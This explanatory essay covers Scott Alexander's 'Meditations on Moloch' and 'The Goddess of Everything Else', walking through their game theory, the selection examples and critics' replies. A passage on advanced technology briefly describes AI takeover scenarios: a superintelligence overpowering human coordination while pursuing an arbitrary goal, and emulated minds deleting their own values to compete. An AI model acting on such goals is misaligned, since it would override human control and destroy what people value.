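# Moloch and "The Goddess of Everything Else": Scott Alexander's allegories of competition and selection

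## The two texts, their sources and the basic ideas

"Meditations on Moloch" and "The Goddess of Everything Else" are two pieces by Scott Alexander about how competition affects the things people care about. Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist, born in 1984, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and later its successor, Astral Codex Ten. He had earlier posted as "Yvain" on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and artificial intelligence, and both pieces draw on ideas that were familiar to its regular users.

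Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* appeared on Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. It is a long essay that combines game theory and literary criticism. It claims that competitors under enough pressure give up what they value for an advantage that vanishes once everyone has done the same, and that only a power above all of them could end this for good. Moloch is Alexander's name for the pressure. *The Goddess of Everything Else* followed on the same blog on 17 August 2015. It is a short fable in half-metrical prose. By contrast, it claims that creatures made only to kill, consume, multiply and conquer come to cooperate and make art by following that drive, and in the end become free of it.

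### The name Moloch

In the Bible, Moloch is a false god to whom worshippers sacrifice children. The linguist Mark Liberman, in *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on the blog Language Log, counts five mentions in Leviticus, four in Kings and one each in Jeremiah, Amos and Acts. He also quotes a figurative sense from Wiktionary, a person or thing that requires a very costly sacrifice. Liberman had come across a paper that used the name for competition between AI systems, and he wondered why it was Moloch, since the Bible tells similar stories about Baal, Dagon and the golden calf. The paper's bibliography led him to Alexander. Moloch suits Alexander's essay better than Baal would because, towards the end, Alexander describes the god as always offering the same deal, in which people throw what they love most into the fire and receive power in return.

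Alexander took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's "Howl" (1955), one of the best-known poems of the Beat Generation. In Part I, Ginsberg mourns "the best minds" of his generation. In Part II, he asks what destroyed them and answers with the word Moloch, which Liberman counts 39 times. Ginsberg gives Moloch a body made of machines and institutions: "Moloch whose mind is pure machinery! Moloch whose blood is running money!" Its fingers are armies and its eyes are blind windows. Liberman traces the idea to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*, in which a factory machine turns into a Moloch that swallows workers.

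EBSCO's *Howl by Allen Ginsberg* gives the usual reading, that Moloch stands for capitalism and the military-industrial complex. Alexander grants that capitalism is a big part of it but thinks it doesn't quite fit, and he asks what it would mean for capitalism's fate to be "a cloud of sexless hydrogen". He was impressed that Ginsberg pictures a whole civilization as one individual.

The essay's question comes from a joke in the *Principia Discordia*, the mock scripture of a parody religion. A man called Malaclypse complains to the goddess that people everywhere hurt, plunder and imprison one another. She asks what the matter is with that, if it's what they want to do. He says that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she replies, "Oh. Well, then stop." Much of the essay is an attempt to explain why people can't stop.

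### Bostrom, Land and Hanson

One version of the essay opens with a passage missing from the common text. In it, Alexander says that he had been reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ginsberg's poem, and Nick Land on Gnon that month. They had begun to seem to him like partial descriptions of the same thing, as in the parable of the blind men and the elephant.

*Superintelligence* (2014) is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outthink people. Alexander draws on it for the most extreme scenarios in his argument, in which minds can copy themselves at will and a single machine might become strong enough to end all competition. He also takes from Bostrom a passing remark about a "dictatorless dystopia", a society that lasts even though every citizen, including its leaders, hates it.

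Land is a philosopher of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that grew up on blogs. "Gnon" is the acronym of "Nature and Nature's God" reversed, with an *o* in place of the *a*. In *Rationalist Gods*, a collection of such deities, niplav (2019) quotes Land's 2013 definition: "Gnon is no less than reality, whatever else is believed." According to Alexander, the doctrine holds that a society that ignores nature's constraints declines and falls, so people ought to conform to them. Alexander agrees that the constraints are real but sees no reason to be loyal to them, and he proposes to placate Gnon only enough to avoid starvation and invasion.

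The economist Robin Hanson supplied the phrase "dream time" in *This is the Dream Time*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and since the galaxy has some 10^70 atoms, even that rate of growth must eventually stop. Population can keep growing, because groups that want many children, such as the Hutterites, outgrow the rest. Income per person then falls back towards subsistence unless some strong central control prevents it. On this view, the present is a brief exception in which people are rich enough to hold false beliefs and unadaptive values and still survive. Hanson borrows the Aboriginal Australian term "dreamtime" for such an age.

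Alexander accepts most of this picture but reaches the opposite verdict. Hanson calls present-day beliefs and values delusions, and says that humanity's near-subsistence descendants will be "basically happy". For Alexander, those unadaptive values include art, science, philosophy and love, and a future in which competition eliminates them is a nightmare. Hanson had anticipated this kind of horror. He expected the most dramatic stories about the dreamtime to be tragedies about people who saw the long adaptive ages coming and tried without success to prevent them.

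### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of situations where each person's result depends on what the others do. The prisoner's dilemma is its standard model of how people end up with a result none of them wants. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the usual story, the police question two suspects in separate rooms, and cooperating means keeping silent to protect the other. The first number in each cell of the table is what player A earns, and the second is what player B earns. Higher numbers are better.

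| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have customary names: the temptation to defect, T = 5; the reward for mutual cooperation, R = 3; the punishment for mutual defection, P = 1; and the sucker's payoff, S = 0, which goes to a cooperator whose partner defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. When the same two players meet repeatedly, theorists usually also require that 2R > T + S. Here 6 > 5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.

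If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns A more whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players cooperate, either can go from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who changes alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is still worse for both players than mutual cooperation, and they would switch to cooperating if they could do so together and trust each other to keep cooperating.

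Alexander leaves out the numbers and casts the players as "two very dumb libertarians". He adds the idea of a god's-eye view, the standpoint of someone who could choose for all the competitors at once. From that standpoint both prisoners should clearly cooperate, but each can choose only for himself. Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. In a multipolar trap, each of several competitors makes the move that is best for itself, the result is worse for all of them, and none can escape alone.

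### The country of electric shocks

Alexander introduces these traps with his own elaboration of Bostrom's remark, which he admits is contrived. A country has two rules. Every person must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule, speaks out against it or fails to enforce it. The rules are so firmly established by tradition that everyone expects everyone else to enforce them.

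A citizen who obeys on a given day suffers eight hours of pain, but one who refuses is killed, provided that the neighbours do their part. They will, because a neighbour who holds back from the killing becomes the next to die, as does anyone who spares that neighbour. The threat works without a tyrant. Universal obedience is a Nash equilibrium, and it would be one even if everyone, including the police and the president, loathed the arrangement.

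The country differs from the prisoner's dilemma because it has a second, far better equilibrium, in which everyone refuses to obey. If one day nobody enforced the rules, nobody would have a reason to pick up the electrodes, and nobody would gain by going back to killing those who didn't. Prisoners who promise each other to cooperate still have a reason to break the promise, but the citizens only need to stop at the same moment and be confident that the others are stopping too. The ban on speaking out is therefore important, because it punishes the first person who tries to arrange that moment and keeps the citizens from learning how many of them would join in.

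So the goddess's advice to Malaclypse would work here if everyone took it at once. For any one person it is fatal.

### Selection without intention

Prisoners and citizens look ahead and reason about each other, but selection can produce the same kind of result among creatures that do neither. Selection is the process by which types that copy themselves or survive more become a larger share of a population. Suppose one individual in a hundred belongs to a new type, offspring take after their parents, and the new type leaves ten per cent more offspring than the old. The ratio of new to old then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and after 49 generations the new type is the majority, even if no individual wants or notices the change.

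LessWrong readers knew the point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who founded the forum. His essay *An Alien God* (2007), first published on Overcoming Bias, criticizes the habit of imagining an "Evolution Fairy" that surveys nature and promotes whatever would be a good idea. There is only a correlation between a gene's effect on the body it helps build and the number of copies of that gene in the next generation. Foxes seem designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits to escape foxes. It would be odd for one designer to do both, but this is what one would expect if fox genes and rabbit genes each spread within their own population.

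The lack of a designer also explains nature's cruelty. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive. Numbing the prey as well would take almost no extra effort, but a gene for numbing would leave no more copies of itself, so it does not spread. For a similar reason, old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out. Anyone who wanted to plead for them would find, in Yudkowsky's words, "no one to argue with". He writes that Darwin did in a sense discover the maker of life, and that it resembles H. P. Lovecraft's Azathoth, a blind idiot god, far more than Jehovah. Alexander borrowed both the wasps and the blind idiot god for his essay.

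Selection rewards doing better than others of one's own kind, even when everyone does badly. The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose players inherit their moves instead of choosing them, meet at random, and breed according to their points. In a population of cooperators, a rare defector earns 5 points while the others earn 3, so defectors multiply. They keep spreading at every mixture of the two types, because defecting earns more against either kind of partner. In the end, the population's average falls from 3 points a meeting to 1. Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008) mentions the extreme case, in which the winning genes drive their own species to extinction.

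*The Gift*, though, is mostly about the opposite puzzle, which makes it the chief source of Alexander's second text. In this dialogue, one speaker keeps asking how a process so bloody and stupid could have produced minds capable of love, and the other keeps answering with ordinary causes. Mothers share genes with their children. Hunter-gatherers played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partners, which made returning favours a good strategy. People could tell true friends from fair-weather ones, up to a point, and preferred the true ones, so real devotion was an advantage. Evolution's single criterion is more descendants, but it didn't put that criterion into the minds of the creatures it produced. They came to care about many other things, some of which, like happiness, don't count in selection at all.

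*The Goddess of Everything Else* begins with a list of three related pieces, one of which Alexander marks as especially relevant. He then argues that evil is fertile and that good works by twisting what evil has made. He thinks Tolkien has this backwards, since Tolkien's Morgoth cannot create anything himself and has to twist Elves into Orcs.

He also departs from *The Gift* by including a figure who directs evolution, a goddess in peacock feathers whom he presents "in poetic personification". In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the speaker who supplies the answers asks whether the doubter means that some shadowy figure directed evolution. The doubter immediately says no, and the other speaker explains that positing such a figure wouldn't help, because its own taste for love would have had to come from somewhere, so it must itself have evolved.

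## How the Moloch essay argues that competition destroys values

Alexander gives fourteen examples in *Meditations on Moloch*, and only then says what they have in common. The principle is short, but it combines several claims, any of which could be false. Step by step, the argument is this:

1. Several people, firms, states or organisms compete for X, which might be profit, votes or surviving offspring.
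2. A chance arises to get more X by giving up something else of value.
3. Those who take the chance prosper and displace those who refuse it.
4. Once every remaining competitor has taken it, none of them is ahead of the others any more.
5. The value is gone, and anyone who tries to restore it alone falls behind.
6. New chances keep arising, so the sacrifices continue until the competitors have nothing left to trade for X.

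Alexander uses the term "race to the bottom" for a series of sacrifices in which competitors match what the others give up. The term usually refers to governments undercutting one another's taxes and regulations.

In an invented example, two tailors share a town's trade in proportion to the hours they sew. Each has ten hours a day and spends eight sewing and two playing the violin, so each gets half the trade. If one gives up the violin and sews for all ten hours, she gets 10/18 of the trade, or about 56 per cent. When the other does the same, they return to half each, but the town has lost four hours of music a day. If only one of them then takes up the violin again, her share drops to 8/18, or about 44 per cent.

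Whether the tailor can keep playing music depends on how much trade she needs to stay in business. If 40 per cent is enough, she can keep playing and accept having the smaller shop, but if she needs 45 per cent, she must stop playing or close. Alexander's claim that those who refuse the sacrifice disappear assumes that margins are thin, and much of the dispute about the essay is over how often they are.

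### The rats who gave up art

Alexander's purest example is a story about rats on an island, a version of the Malthusian trap. The trap is named after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until food runs short.

The first rats to arrive find plenty of plants to eat, and they spend their days lounging and composing great works of art. They have a dozen children each, who each have a dozen more. Within a few generations there are ten thousand rats, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of every new generation die. One sect abandons art to spend more time looking for food. Its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats in each generation, so after a while no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to bring it back dies out.

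After art, the rats lose other values to competition. A sect that limits itself to two children per couple disappears among its more numerous neighbours. If cannibalism gives a sect an advantage, cannibals take over the island. When rat scientists warn that the nuts are running out, a few sects eat less, but greedier rats outcompete them. The nuts run out, most of the rats die, and the cycle begins again. Even campaigning against the cycle takes time that other rats spend eating and breeding.

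Art can disappear from the island even if no rat is stupid or wicked or changes its mind, because the artists may leave fewer descendants. This makes the rats a harder case than the tailors, who could agree to keep Sundays free. But the story assumes that art never helps a rat find food or a mate, that children stay in their parents' sect, and that no authority can make rules for all the sects. Art might survive if any of these assumptions were false. Alexander himself says that real evolution is not quite as Malthusian as the island.

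### Intense and weak competition

Alexander groups his examples by how intense the competition is. In examples 1 to 10 it is intense, and he says anyone who won't make the sacrifice dies out. A sweatshop owner may want to pay his workers more, and so may his rivals, but whoever raises wages alone has to raise prices and goes bankrupt. Parents take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, and end up in the same houses with less time for their children. The other cases are the prisoner's dilemma, auctions in which people pay ten dollars for a one-dollar bill, polluting fish farms, the rats, the farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers, arms races, cancer, and governments that compete for business.

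In examples 11 to 14, some outside force, usually social stigma, holds the competition back, so things don't keep getting worse. But resources still go to waste, and nobody inside the system can stop it. Students choose colleges for their prestige because employers look at it. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics on her own gets fewer striking results than her colleagues. Politicians who oppose subsidies to corporations risk losing donations to rivals who support them. When Alexander wrote, 9 per cent of Americans approved of Congress, but 62 per cent of those who knew who their own representative was approved of that representative. This is because each member serves one district at the expense of the others.

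Only the intense cases support the conclusion that competition eliminates a value altogether. The line between the groups is rougher than the numbering suggests, because nobody dies out in a dollar auction and many countries that spend little on defence still exist.

### The four restraints

If only the six steps were at work, everyone would have been living at bare subsistence for a long time. Alexander compares incentives to terrain and institutions to rivers, which follow the terrain downhill. He asks why civilization has so often moved uphill instead, and gives four reasons.

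Excess resources are one thing that can keep competition from destroying values. Food is scarce in the deep sea, but now and then a whale carcass sinks to the bottom. For a short time, the animals that find it have more food than they could want. Then more animals arrive, the faster breeders multiply, the carcass runs out, and the animals go back to starving. Alexander thinks humanity lives in "an age of whalefall", his version of Hanson's dream time. While the surplus lasts, people can spend some of it on music or philosophy without losing everything to competitors who don't.

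Physical limits are another restraint. Slaves deprived of food and sleep produce less, so an owner's own interest puts some limit on his cruelty. A sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each one and then raise it. Alexander adds, following the historian John Moes, that slavery in the American South was probably an inefficient exception and that ancient owners often paid their slaves or let them earn their freedom. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* (2015), a point-by-point reply, the blogger José Luis Ricón disputes this, following the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued that Southern slavery was efficient. If Fogel is right, physical limits protected the slaves even less than Alexander supposed.

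Some competitions also reward satisfying people, which Alexander calls utility maximization. Firms win by pleasing customers, and politicians by pleasing voters. He imagines an Ethiopian coffee plantation owner who sells to Americans and would sacrifice anything for a slight advantage over his rivals. But if the coffee gets too bad, the Americans will stop buying it, and if he treats his workers too badly, they will leave.

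Small changes can break this connection. A pesticide increases the yield and makes customers ill, but they don't know about it and the government hasn't yet regulated it. After a baby boom, five workers compete for each job, so the owner can cut wages. Then someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, and the workers' welfare no longer affects the owner's profit. Some values never had this protection. The plantation may occupy the habitat of a rare bird or another tribe's burial ground, and if neither the buyers nor the workers care, the owner has no commercial reason to care.

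Finally, people coordinate, which Alexander describes as making agreements and having some means of enforcing them. Governments have laws and police, but students who shun cheaters also have a rule and a punishment, and so do guilds, religions and groups of friends. He considers coordination the only good reason of the four, though he doesn't trust it completely, because institutions are made up of people who compete for jobs and status and can fall into traps of their own.

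### What technology does to the restraints

The argument depends on people having chances to gain an advantage by sacrificing a value, and new technology creates those chances. Before the steam engine, for example, nobody polluted the air to make goods faster. Alexander therefore returns to the four restraints and asks how very advanced technology would affect each one.

Alexander expects physical limits to be the easiest to overcome. Drugs could let slaves work without sleep or dull their distress, GPS could locate runaways, and robots wouldn't need sleep at all. A mind running on a computer could copy itself almost instantly, without pregnancy or childhood, and would keep doing so until the copies filled all available hardware. The growing population would also use up any excess resources.

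Businesses and politicians would also have less need to satisfy people. Once a robot can do everything a person with an IQ of 80 can do, better and cheaper, employers have no reason to hire such people. Alexander expects that threshold to rise to 120 and then to 180. People without wages have little to spend, so firms no longer need them as customers either. He also expects propaganda to improve faster than people's ability to resist it, which would let politicians win votes without governing well.

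The internet makes coordination easier by helping people find one another and organize. But the people who coordinate need more force than their opponents, and a superintelligent machine would have more than everyone else combined. Alexander also worries that people who build untraceable ways of selling things to get around foolish governments may regret it after a bioweapon disaster.

Alexander thinks this competition could end in one of two ways. In the future Yudkowsky fears, a superintelligence pursues some arbitrary goal, traditionally making paper clips, and destroys everything else in the process. In the other, which Hanson describes but doesn't consider a nightmare, emulated humans, minds copied from brains into software, compete with one another and can edit their own code. Those who delete their love of art or philosophy outcompete those who keep it. The emulated humans might even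 lose consciousness, leaving what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children", a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit.

The example of the emulated humans fits the six steps exactly, but the paper-clip machine doesn't. Once the machine has won, it has no competitors, and in Alexander's account people build it because they aren't clever enough to give it the right goal. Ricón complains that the essay has moved from prisoner's dilemmas to quite different problems. Competition could still contribute to such an accident by making the builders hurry, but showing this would take a further step in the argument.

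### Can people agree to stop?

Ricón thinks Alexander portrays people as too selfish. He suggests that most of the traps would be much easier to escape if people were 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. Real prisoners often cooperate, and most people deal with the same partners repeatedly.

Even selfish players can have reason to cooperate when a game repeats. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and continues after each round with probability *p*. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperation earns 3 a round, for an average total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting at the start earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation earns at least as much when *p* is 1/2 or higher. Two people who expect to meet again may not need a government to make them cooperate, although in a crowd it is harder to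 notice who defected and punish only that person.

Ricón also suggests a way out for the country of electric shocks. A citizen could criticize the rules over dinner with relatives, who hate the shocks too and are unlikely to kill a family member. They could then talk to their friends one at a time, until everyone knew that everyone objected. The plan depends on almost nobody informing on the others. If each conversation is 99 per cent safe, the chance that a hundred all stay secret is only about 37 per cent.

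Ricón's objection to comparing markets with evolution is more serious. Unlike evolution, people can see a shortage coming and prepare for it, sign contracts, copy a better method or stop fighting. In early 2000, for example, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were competing fiercely but merged on equal terms because they feared a financial crash would ruin them both. Ricón also cites research that found no race to the bottom in pollution control, though he concedes some evidence of one in labour regulation.

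All this helps the tailors much more than the rats. People with foresight and some goodwill can choose not to make a sacrifice, but neither quality helps if those who refuse leave fewer successors. Ricón answers that the rats could agree on a limit and punish those who break it, or divide the island into plots so that each sect can limit its own numbers. Either plan needs someone to enforce rules or property rights, just as his contract for the fish farmers needs a court. He grants that education and science suffer from real coordination problems, and that nobody yet knows how to deal with emulated minds or a hostile superintelligence.

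### How perfect must the competition be?

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that readers who despair are imagining something close to perfect competition. In this economic model, many firms sell an identical product to many well-informed buyers, anyone can enter or leave the market, and moving goods costs nothing. The price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, so a firm that spends anything extra, for instance on better working conditions that don't raise output, loses money.

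Mowshowitz goes through the fourteen examples and finds that in most of them, competition hasn't destroyed what people value. Coffee growers don't keep poisoning their coffee. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on their armies. Scientists have cooperated to expose bad statistics. Congress is the only example he accepts, though he says he has imagined much worse ones.

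In *Perfect Competition*, the sequel to *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy every value except the one people compete on. He concludes that competition must be imperfect, because the world still has plenty of value. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks competition has already destroyed nearly everything else we value, but Alexander doesn't think that. He argues that four restraints on competition have prevented it. That coffee is safe today doesn't show what would happen if technology removed those restraints.

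The sequel gives a reason why very harsh conditions might not last even then. People under extreme pressure neglect work that brings benefits only later, such as raising children or repairing infrastructure. Sooner or later a shock brings down the weakened order, and something else replaces it. Mowshowitz concedes that this collapse might not happen in a static future with very advanced technology, where shocks could stop coming, and that a strong enough AI would be a different problem.

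Alexander also describes imperfect markets that are worse for firms than perfectly competitive ones. Firms spend heavily to enter because they hope for later profits, then can't get out when too many others have done the same, and they can end up losing money. His examples are ride-hailing and, in some periods, airlines.

Mowshowitz also claims, though he admits he hasn't yet justified it, that giving up everything one values is almost never more efficient, and that people mostly do it so that others will notice. If so, the sacrifice often helps them get ahead only because the people who judge them want to see it, and a rival organization with different judges might do better.

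### Values that help to win

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks in *Moloch* whether competitors can trade one quality for another. A politician who can win on either appearance or substance may drop substance altogether, but one who needs a minimum of both can't. Suppose a candidate has ten units of effort, and each unit wins two votes if it goes into appearance and one if it goes into substance. The best campaign is then all appearance. If voters reject anyone who puts fewer than three units into substance, the best campaign has seven units of appearance and three of substance, and fiercer competition doesn't push substance any lower.

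Armstrong adds that information can protect the coffee drinkers, because people readily take an interest in news that their food is harming them, and better technology should make such harms easier to detect. Ricón likewise expects laboratories, governments or consumers to find out about the pesticide. But technology can also remove the plantation owner's need for a minimum number of contented workers. Once a robot has replaced them, publicity about their poverty won't restore that need.

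Shovelain (2020), in *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, draws the conflict as a graph. The horizontal axis shows how far humanity achieves its ultimate values, and the vertical axis shows competitiveness, meaning success in war, politics, persuasion and business. On the frontier, nobody can improve one without reducing the other. For example, an army with a fixed amount of iron is on such a frontier when it can make more swords only by making fewer shields. Inside the frontier, values and competitiveness can improve together.

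Suppose that value and competitiveness can add up to at most 10. A society with 3 of value and 4 of competitiveness can move to 5 and 5, gaining on both. From there it can become more competitive only by losing some of what it values. Shovelain expects early progress to improve both, and the world then to slide along the frontier towards maximum competitiveness once technology has reached its limit or changes slowly. He bases this direction on his definition of competitiveness, under which competitive things are those that last and spread, and on the assumption that most ways of spreading don't serve human values. The graph alone doesn't establish it, and a society with strong enough rules could move towards greater value instead.

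The frontier can also move. If new technology raises the maximum from 10 to 20, the society might go from 5 and 5 to 6 and 14. Its people would have more of what they value, even though that share of the total had fallen from half to less than a third. Rising living standards are therefore compatible with both Alexander's fear and Mowshowitz's optimism. The two views would predict different living standards only if growth slowed while competition continued.

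### Could the plenty be temporary?

If Hanson is right that growth must eventually stop, all the good things on Mowshowitz's list belong to a short and unusual period. In *dreamtime drift*, which looks back at his dream-time post, Hanson recalls that he also expected a more fragmented world with slower innovation, like that of humanity's distant ancestors.

The argument is weak on population. Wages fall to subsistence only if people respond to spare income by having more children, but for about two centuries richer societies have mostly had fewer. Hanson's appeal to fast-growing groups such as the Hutterites works only if their children stay in the group.

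Alexander discusses one group for which this is doubtful, the Quiverfull movement of Christians who want as many children as possible. Its writers calculate that if the movement begins as 2 per cent of the population and has eight children per couple while everyone else has two, it will make up half the population in three generations. The arithmetic is right, because out of every 100 people, the movement's 2 would become 128 while the other 98 stayed at 98. But the writers admit in their own article that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull families lost that many, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would remain, and the movement would shrink.

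Retention over several generations could therefore help distinguish the two views. Comparing industries could help too. If Alexander is right, working conditions and other costly values should deteriorate as profit margins get thinner, especially where customers can't see them. If Mowshowitz is right that sacrifice mostly impresses other people, the worst losses should occur inside organizations with money to spare, where managers compete for promotion. A stronger test would be to watch a place where one restraint disappears, for instance where machines replace workers who had been hard to replace. If law or custom still protected the workers' interests, coordination would have proved stronger than Alexander expected.

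Over the very long run, the outcome may depend on whether a competitor who doesn't race can keep what it has. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether good values have built-in disadvantages even after people can build machines that share them. One commenter on the talk guesses that there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence beats attack in space, which would let slower civilizations keep most of their territory against rivals that only consume. The commenter puts the expected loss at roughly a fifth of the value at stake. The rats in Alexander's essay had no such defence, because every sect ate from the same island.

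### Slack

Alexander later revised part of this argument in *Studies On Slack* (2020), where he argues that total competition is bad even at producing strong competitors. He takes the term "slack" from Mowshowitz and uses it to mean spare resources or freedom from pressure, which lets a competitor keep things that don't help it win now.

Alexander's main example is a planet of eyeless animals. An eye needs three parts, which have to evolve one after another, and each part makes the animal eat 1 per cent more food. A complete eye would be an enormous advantage, but one or two parts are useless. If the least fit always die, an animal with one part dies at once and eyes never evolve. If chance plays a larger role and such animals merely leave 1 per cent fewer offspring, their share relative to the others after a hundred generations is still about 37 per cent of what it was, so there is time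 for a second part to appear. With no competition at all, a few animals might acquire eyes by luck, but eyes wouldn't spread. An intermediate level of competition therefore works best.

Alexander finds the same pattern among people. A researcher whose job is up for review every year does better with five fashionable papers than with the first third of a great discovery. Bell Labs and Xerox could afford long research projects because their parent businesses were monopolies. Japan protected its carmakers with tariffs until Toyota had developed better methods, and then open competition in America helped those methods spread. He says he may have the car history wrong and offers some of his other historical cases as pure speculation.

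Nobody can choose slack alone. Alexander imagines animals that could grow a shield against rare solar flares but would need 1 per cent more food to do so. Between flares, the unshielded animals outcompete the shielded ones, so almost all the animals die when the next flare comes. In a laboratory experiment he describes, scientists favoured groups of insects that kept their numbers low, hoping they would evolve to have fewer children, but the insects evolved to eat one another's children instead.

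Slack can survive when selection acts on two levels and the group has rules that bind its members. Universities compete, and one that gives good researchers tenure may produce better work and attract more money. The tenured researcher no longer has to win every year. Bodies control cancer in a similar way, because genes that restrain dividing cells help the whole animal survive and reproduce. In both cases, competition between groups favours rules that limit competition inside them. Alexander doesn't claim this always happens. One commenter objected that a selfish researcher with tenure would just play video games.

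In the Moloch essay, outside competition doomed any society that tried to protect its values behind a wall. Here the same competition can reward the society for having protected them. The rats might keep their art if the island had several colonies and the artistic ones invented better boats. But this saves only values that later help the group, as eyes eventually help the animal. If art never led to boats or anything else useful, a colony that dropped it would still have a small advantage over one that kept it. The mechanism also doesn't help at the highest level, among states or civilizations, because they have no larger group around them to impose rules.

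## Which games the name Moloch covers

Alexander's fourteen examples are different games, so an outside power that imposes rules would help in some and be unnecessary in others. Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who has done much to popularize the name, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that Moloch usually acts on a "multi-way prisoner's dilemma". This describes the fish farms well, but not the dollar auction or the country of electric shocks. The table sorts all fourteen examples by structure.

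| Structure and examples | Players and choices | Why the bad result is stable | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-person prisoner's dilemma:** the two prisoners | Suspects keep silent or confess | Confessing pays more whatever the other does | A penalty for confessing, or repeated meetings |
| **Many-person public-goods problem:** fish farms, Congress | Farms filter their waste or don't; members serve the nation or their own district | Whoever helps pays the whole cost and gets a tiny part of the benefit | Enforced rules, or fewer and larger owners |
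| **Dollar auction** | Bidders raise or stop | The loser pays too, so one more raise looks cheaper than stopping | Stay out, or agree on a limit beforehand |
| **Arms race:** armies, two-income families, governments bidding for business, politicians courting donors | Rivals spend more or hold back | Only the lead over rivals counts, and whoever stops falls behind | Mutual limits that each side can check |
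| **Selection in a population:** rats, sweatshops, farming peoples, cancer | Each type has a trait, and nobody needs to choose it | Those who bear the cost of the valued trait leave fewer successors | Change which type leaves more successors |
| **Bad convention:** college prestige, scientific statistics | People follow a custom or drop it | Dropping it alone is costly | Confidence that the others will drop it too |

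Several examples would fit in more than one row. A sweatshop owner chooses what wages to pay, as a prisoner chooses whether to confess, but bankruptcy also removes owners who choose badly. Students who pick a college for its prestige are following a convention, but they are also in a race with one another for places.

One way to tell a dilemma from a convention is to ask what a person would do if everyone else already behaved well. A prisoner whose partner is sure to keep silent still gains by confessing, but Alexander's scientists would adopt stricter statistics if everyone else did. If a lone scientist could still win attention with the old methods, the scientists would face a dilemma after all, and journals would have to refuse papers that used them.

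### Contests that escalate

In a dollar auction, the highest bidder gets a dollar bill, but the runner-up also has to pay what he bid. Suppose Ann has bid 80 cents and Bob 90. Ann loses 80 cents if she stops, but breaks even if she bids a dollar and Bob stops. Bob would then lose 90 cents by stopping, but only 10 cents by winning with a bid of $1.10. The same reasoning applies at nine dollars, so someone can end up paying ten dollars for the bill.

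A bidder's best move depends on what the other bidder will do. If Bob is certain to keep raising, Ann should stop at once, and if he is about to give up, she should raise. The bidding continues because each hopes the other will give up first. Anyone who understands the rules can stay out, and two people who trust each other can let one of them win with a ten-cent bid and split the remaining 90 cents. Stopping is much harder once both have made large bids.

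Countries and families often can't stay out of a competition. The economist Robert H. Frank calls contests over rank "positional arms races". Parents who take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools are in such a race, because a family that refuses the second job may be outbid by one that takes it.

Whether an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the governments want. A government that would most like to be the only one with weapons will arm whatever its neighbour does, so a treaty needs some penalty for breaking it. A government that arms only out of fear would disarm if it could be sure that its neighbour had done so, and a treaty between two such governments may need only inspectors.

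### The fish farms in numbers

The fish farms come from Alexander's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a critique of the belief that free markets always work better than government. The 2017 version is a repost of a piece he wrote about five years earlier. A thousand companies each own one farm on a lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's pollution costs $300 a month to run.

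If *k* farms have no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Earnings with a filter | Earnings without | Total for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

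In Alexander's example, Steve is the first farmer to disconnect his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 because his waste fouls his own water too, so he gains $299. The other 999 farms lose $999 between them, so each disconnected filter costs the farms a total of $700.

A farmer gains $299 a month by disconnecting his filter, however many others have already done it. Once more than 300 farms pollute, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone had a filter, but a farmer who reconnected his filter alone would lose another $299. Once more than 700 farms have disconnected, those that still use filters lose money every month. When all the farms have disconnected, each farmer's income has fallen from $700 a month to nothing, even though each gained by disconnecting his own filter.

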